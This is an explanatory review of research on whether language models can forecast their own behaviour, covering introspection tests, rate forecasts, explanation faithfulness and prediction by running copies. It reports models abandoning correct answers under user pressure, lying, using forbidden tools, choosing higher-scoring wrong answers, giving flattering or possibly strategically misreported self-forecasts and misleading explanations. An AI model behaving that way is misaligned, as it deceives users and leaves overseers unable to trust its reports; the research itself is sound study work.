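Model A forecasts its own behaviour better than model B does, but it forecasts B's behaviour just as well, so A may only be better at forecasting in general. If B had forecast its own behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time, each model would have forecast itself better than the other did, which a difference in general skill couldn't explain on its own.

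In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues included tests of self-prediction in *Me, Myself, and AI*, a dataset for measuring what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. All the models did only marginally better than chance when they had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

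The same year, in *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. The model saw a prompt and a question about the response it would give, such as what the second word would be. The researchers found the correct answer by running the model on the prompt. They also trained other models to predict the same model's responses, but it still predicted itself better, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

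Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the training with four newer models. On kinds of prompt left out of the training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent and Qwen3-30B's from 34 to 70 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 43 per cent for each. A Gemma model improved by 12 points and a DeepSeek model by 9. These figures compare each model with itself before training, so they show that models can learn to predict their own behaviour, but not that they do so better than an equally informed observer.

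Song and colleagues questioned Binder's conclusion in 2025. They argued that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. A model could therefore predict itself better than other models do without having any special access to its own workings. Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

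### Self-modelling and introspection

Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and thinks this is because each has access to its own learned concepts. But he treats this as self-modelling, which he distinguishes from introspection. For a model's description of its internal state to count as introspective, he requires that:

- the description is accurate
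- it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description
- the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read
- the description comes from a representation of the state itself, for example of having a thought about love, and not just from an impulse to write "love".

A model could predict its behaviour accurately without representing its own thinking. For example, it could predict that it will recommend the red wine by running part of the computation that would lead to that recommendation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's results are consistent with this kind of simulation. The simulation would still give the model privileged access.

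Lindsey tested for introspection by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He added a pattern associated with a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, he forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional. Its answer seems to have depended on a trace of what it had been about to write, which is more like remembering an intention than predicting behaviour.

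Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models because nobody outside Anthropic can access their activations. Their result shows that Lindsey's design doesn't rule out this simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that Claude would fail the added trials.

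They also re-examined a study in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal states. One label records how strongly a model represents a fact it knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt gives evidence for Rome. Gemma-3-27B had picked the right one of three possible labels 48 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the names "Paris" and "Rome" was right 55 per cent of the time, so the model's score didn't require access to its internal states.

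These tests of introspection don't establish how well a model can predict its own behaviour. A friend can predict what you'll order from what you've ordered before, without access to your thoughts, and a model might be able to predict its own behaviour the same way.

### Forecasting how often it will do something

Binder's task is about a single response, but people who use a model usually want to know how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked models to forecast how often they would behave in a given way. In one evaluation, a model answers 20 exam questions in each of many subjects, and a user then insists that a different answer is right. The rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that the model abandons.

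Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the rates, and 0 means they don't help predict which rates are higher. They gave a 0 to any model that made the same forecast for every subject.

They used nine evaluations, which also covered demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of forbidden tools and breaking an airline's booking rules. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and counted the two settings separately, which makes twelve models. The average correlations were:

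| Information given | Model's forecast about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |

With the exact questions, the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Still, if the model had useful privileged access, it should have done better when the question was about itself, and it did not.

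Claude Sonnet 4's advantage with the behavioural record was statistically significant, but the model may just be better at reading records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own forecast did (0.24). This comparison favours the other models, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, using one forecast at a time, a model's forecasts correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of other models (0.25).

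These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing particular to know about any of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know from the correlation r between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and from the highest correlation c that a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the measurements:

share specific to the model = 1 − (r/c)²

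For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. It was about 0.97 for following the airline's rules.

Models therefore had the most to know about themselves in the airline evaluation, but it is a weak test for other reasons. It had only seven conditions in the final test, and the model saw only the opening of a long conversation with a customer. The evaluation of demographic bias is a better test. It had 33 conditions, a model-specific share of 0.76, and questions that a model could read in full. The correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general. (Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude five of the twelve models, whose rates were too noisy to score.)

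The forecasts did contain a little information that other models' behaviour didn't already supply. After adjustment for that behaviour, forecasts made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates. But a model could achieve this correlation by reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

Frontier models didn't forecast themselves significantly better than small ones. In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for their forecasts from a description was 0.02 higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This interval is too wide to rule out a modest advantage.

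### The flattering bias

Models forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 and 2 points higher, respectively. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final results, but they had predicted beforehand that models would understate their rates.

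A model's flattering forecast about itself is sometimes more accurate than its forecast about AI agents in general. In an evaluation of whether a model picks a wrong answer that scores higher, forecasts from a description were 2 points too low about the model itself and 31 points too high about AI agents in general. Across all the evaluations, the average size of the error in forecasts from the exact questions was 23 points about the model itself and 24 points about AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general therefore removes most of the bias towards flattering forecasts but doesn't make the forecasts more precise.

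Forecasts were furthest below the actual rates in the evaluation of forbidden tool use. Every model forecast that it would never use the tools, which was too low by 42 points on average. Forecasts about AI agents in general were also too low, by 35 points.

Models might be able to predict how often they engage in a behaviour but misreport it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models with a technique from survey research, in which the model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in. Comparing the answers for lists with and without a sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour without a direct admission. These forecasts had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour, so the technique revealed no hidden knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

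The wording of the question had a large effect on the prediction. When given a short description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would pick the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. When the description explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0 per cent.

Blandfort and Pawar noticed that models often answer "would you?" questions by stating a policy, such as "I would not", but answer questions about a typical AI assistant by estimating a frequency. In one comparison, 72 per cent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, as were 49 per cent of answers about AI agents in general.

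This resembles transparency, where someone answers "will you have toast?" by considering whether to have it, though the comparison goes beyond what Blandfort and Pawar claim. When you tell a waiter that you will have white wine, you are usually right because you then act on the decision you have just stated. But a model's answer in one conversation has no effect on the separate runs that measure its behaviour, so its forecast may be poor even if the policy it states is sincere.

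### Training that changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to forecast their own behaviour from records of it. They measured how much more often a model endorses a kind of behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". If a model endorses risk-taking 80 per cent of the time when the endorsing answer is "yes" and 50 per cent when it is "no", the gap is 30 points. These gaps vary widely between models, so knowing what is typical of AI assistants helps little in forecasting them.

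All four models improved, but the training also changed the gaps that they were learning to forecast. The middle three columns give correlations:

| Model | Before training | After training, with its old behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
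| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

Qwen shows the problem most clearly. Its new forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so anyone who checked them only against the training records would have overestimated their accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar say something similar of Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, but these figures don't support that, because Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour better than its old.

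Training a model to predict its own behaviour can change that behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. Another round of training on fresh records could correct the forecasts, but it might change the behaviour again. The process settles only if a round leaves the behaviour unchanged. A contrary diner changes her order because she hears the forecast, but these models change without being given one. They suggest that this happens because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both the forecasts and the behaviour.

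The improvement was also narrow. Training on rates didn't consistently help models that could see the exact test questions. Training Llama to predict single responses, as in Binder's study, raised its accuracy on that task by 28 points, but its average correlation when predicting rates from a description rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can therefore learn to predict what it would write next without learning how it tends to behave.

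### Explaining and predicting single answers

Two other studies from 2026 concern what led a model to a particular answer, and they seem to disagree about privileged access.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising responses in ordinary use and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, a program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names had caused the error. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b".

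Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. After training, the models did much better, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no information about them beyond the conversation.

In a test for privileged access, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both are small, so this doesn't show what a much larger model could learn.

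Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each of the 18 would say about a similar patient, with and without reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

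If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or one-third. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation gave a larger gain in all five families they tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have privileged access. The advantage is small in practice. If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, 3 more points of gain add 9 correct predictions per 1,000.

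The studies reach different conclusions partly because they compare the target with different rivals. Karvonen and colleagues trained the rival model on the same evidence about the target as the target itself. Mayne and colleagues used a rival that had only happened to give the same answer as the target. If you and a stranger both order red wine, your reasons will predict your next order better than the stranger's will, but a friend who has studied your orders might predict it as well as you. Mayne and colleagues also excluded models from the target's own family, which are probably the most similar to it, so their result doesn't rule out Song's explanation.

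The evidence suggests that a model's explanation of an answer contains some information about that model in particular, but it doesn't yet rule out that an equally informed observer could supply the same information.

An explanation can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads every predictor to the wrong answer, which happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

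### Which limit these failures show

The diagonal argument doesn't explain why models predict their own behaviour badly, because it applies only to forecasts that reach the agent before it acts. Blandfort and Pawar collected the forecasts and measured the behaviour in separate runs, so the models didn't have their forecasts when they acted. The crowding-out thesis doesn't explain it either, because Levi allows forecasts of later choices, and a model that forecasts what it would do in some situation isn't yet choosing what to do there.

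Limits on computing time may matter when a model forecasts its behaviour on a long task, such as dealing with an airline customer. They matter less for a short exam question, because a model that can see the question could write out its answer first and base its forecast on that answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest testing whether models can forecast better this way, even though they don't do it unprompted.

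The main obstacle to self-prediction is more likely to be missing information. A diner remembers many of her past orders, but a language model usually starts a conversation with no record of its earlier ones. Its training data includes a great deal about AI assistants, which would explain why its forecasts of its own behaviour fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis about why training helps with some forecasts and not others. When a model is about to respond to a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response, and training can teach the model to report it. But no single computation represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. Training can only teach it that rate for a certain kind of question, which won't help it predict the rate for other kinds. They haven't tested this hypothesis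 by examining activations.

### Forecasting a model by running a copy

You can also predict what a language model will write without asking it, by running a copy on the same input. A model's random choices usually come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed. A copy with the same weights, input and seed will write the same words if the computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way.

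The condition about arithmetic can fail because computers round their results. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two machines add the same numbers in different orders, the rounding difference could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the response might then differ too.

Without the seed, you can't be sure of any single answer, but you can estimate how likely each one is. If a model gives way 30 per cent of the time and you run the copy 100 times, the standard error of your estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always named a model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35 per cent from each model's own explanations.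 Randomness therefore accounts for only part of what the explanations missed.

A copy is much less useful if you don't know the input. Blandfort and Pawar ran models on newly written scenarios meant to resemble the real tests. The rates they measured correlated with those in the real tests at only 0.14 on average, but at 0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail and similar misconduct. An agent working for hours also receives messages and search results that nobody can supply to the copy in advance.

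Showing the copy's answer to the model changes the model's input, so the model may no longer answer as the copy did. For a choice between "red" and "white", you could run the copy once with each forecast in its input, then show the model a forecast that the copy fulfilled. If the model always chooses the opposite of the forecast it is shown, neither forecast will work.

The same problem arises when a model writes a forecast of its own behaviour and then acts in the same conversation. Blandfort and Pawar assume that asking for a forecast doesn't affect behaviour, which is reasonable when the forecast and the behaviour come from separate runs. But an agent that writes "I won't delete any files" before starting work has that sentence in its context while it works. It might follow the sentence, go against it or ignore it. Researchers could test this by putting different forecasts in the context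 at random and comparing what the agent does. Sherman's experiments on people didn't do this.

### Relying on what a model says it would do

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people shouldn't be reassured when a model says "I would not", because this answer mostly reflects how AI assistants in general behave, with a favourable bias. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the model can test the effect of an edit instead of asking the model about it. Self-forecasts would therefore be most valuable when nobody can run the test, but they also can't be checked in those cases.

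When a model's behaviour can't be measured directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general. The average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with a model's own behaviour, more than twice the correlation for the model's best forecasts about itself. This average works well for predicting behaviour that models share, such as picking high-scoring wrong answers, where the correlation was 0.89.

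For following the airline's rules, where models differ most, the score was −0.09, and the model's own forecasts did little better at 0.11. An airline that wants to know whether a particular model will break its booking rules therefore has to test that model. It should test the model again after any further training, even training meant only to teach it to forecast its own behaviour.
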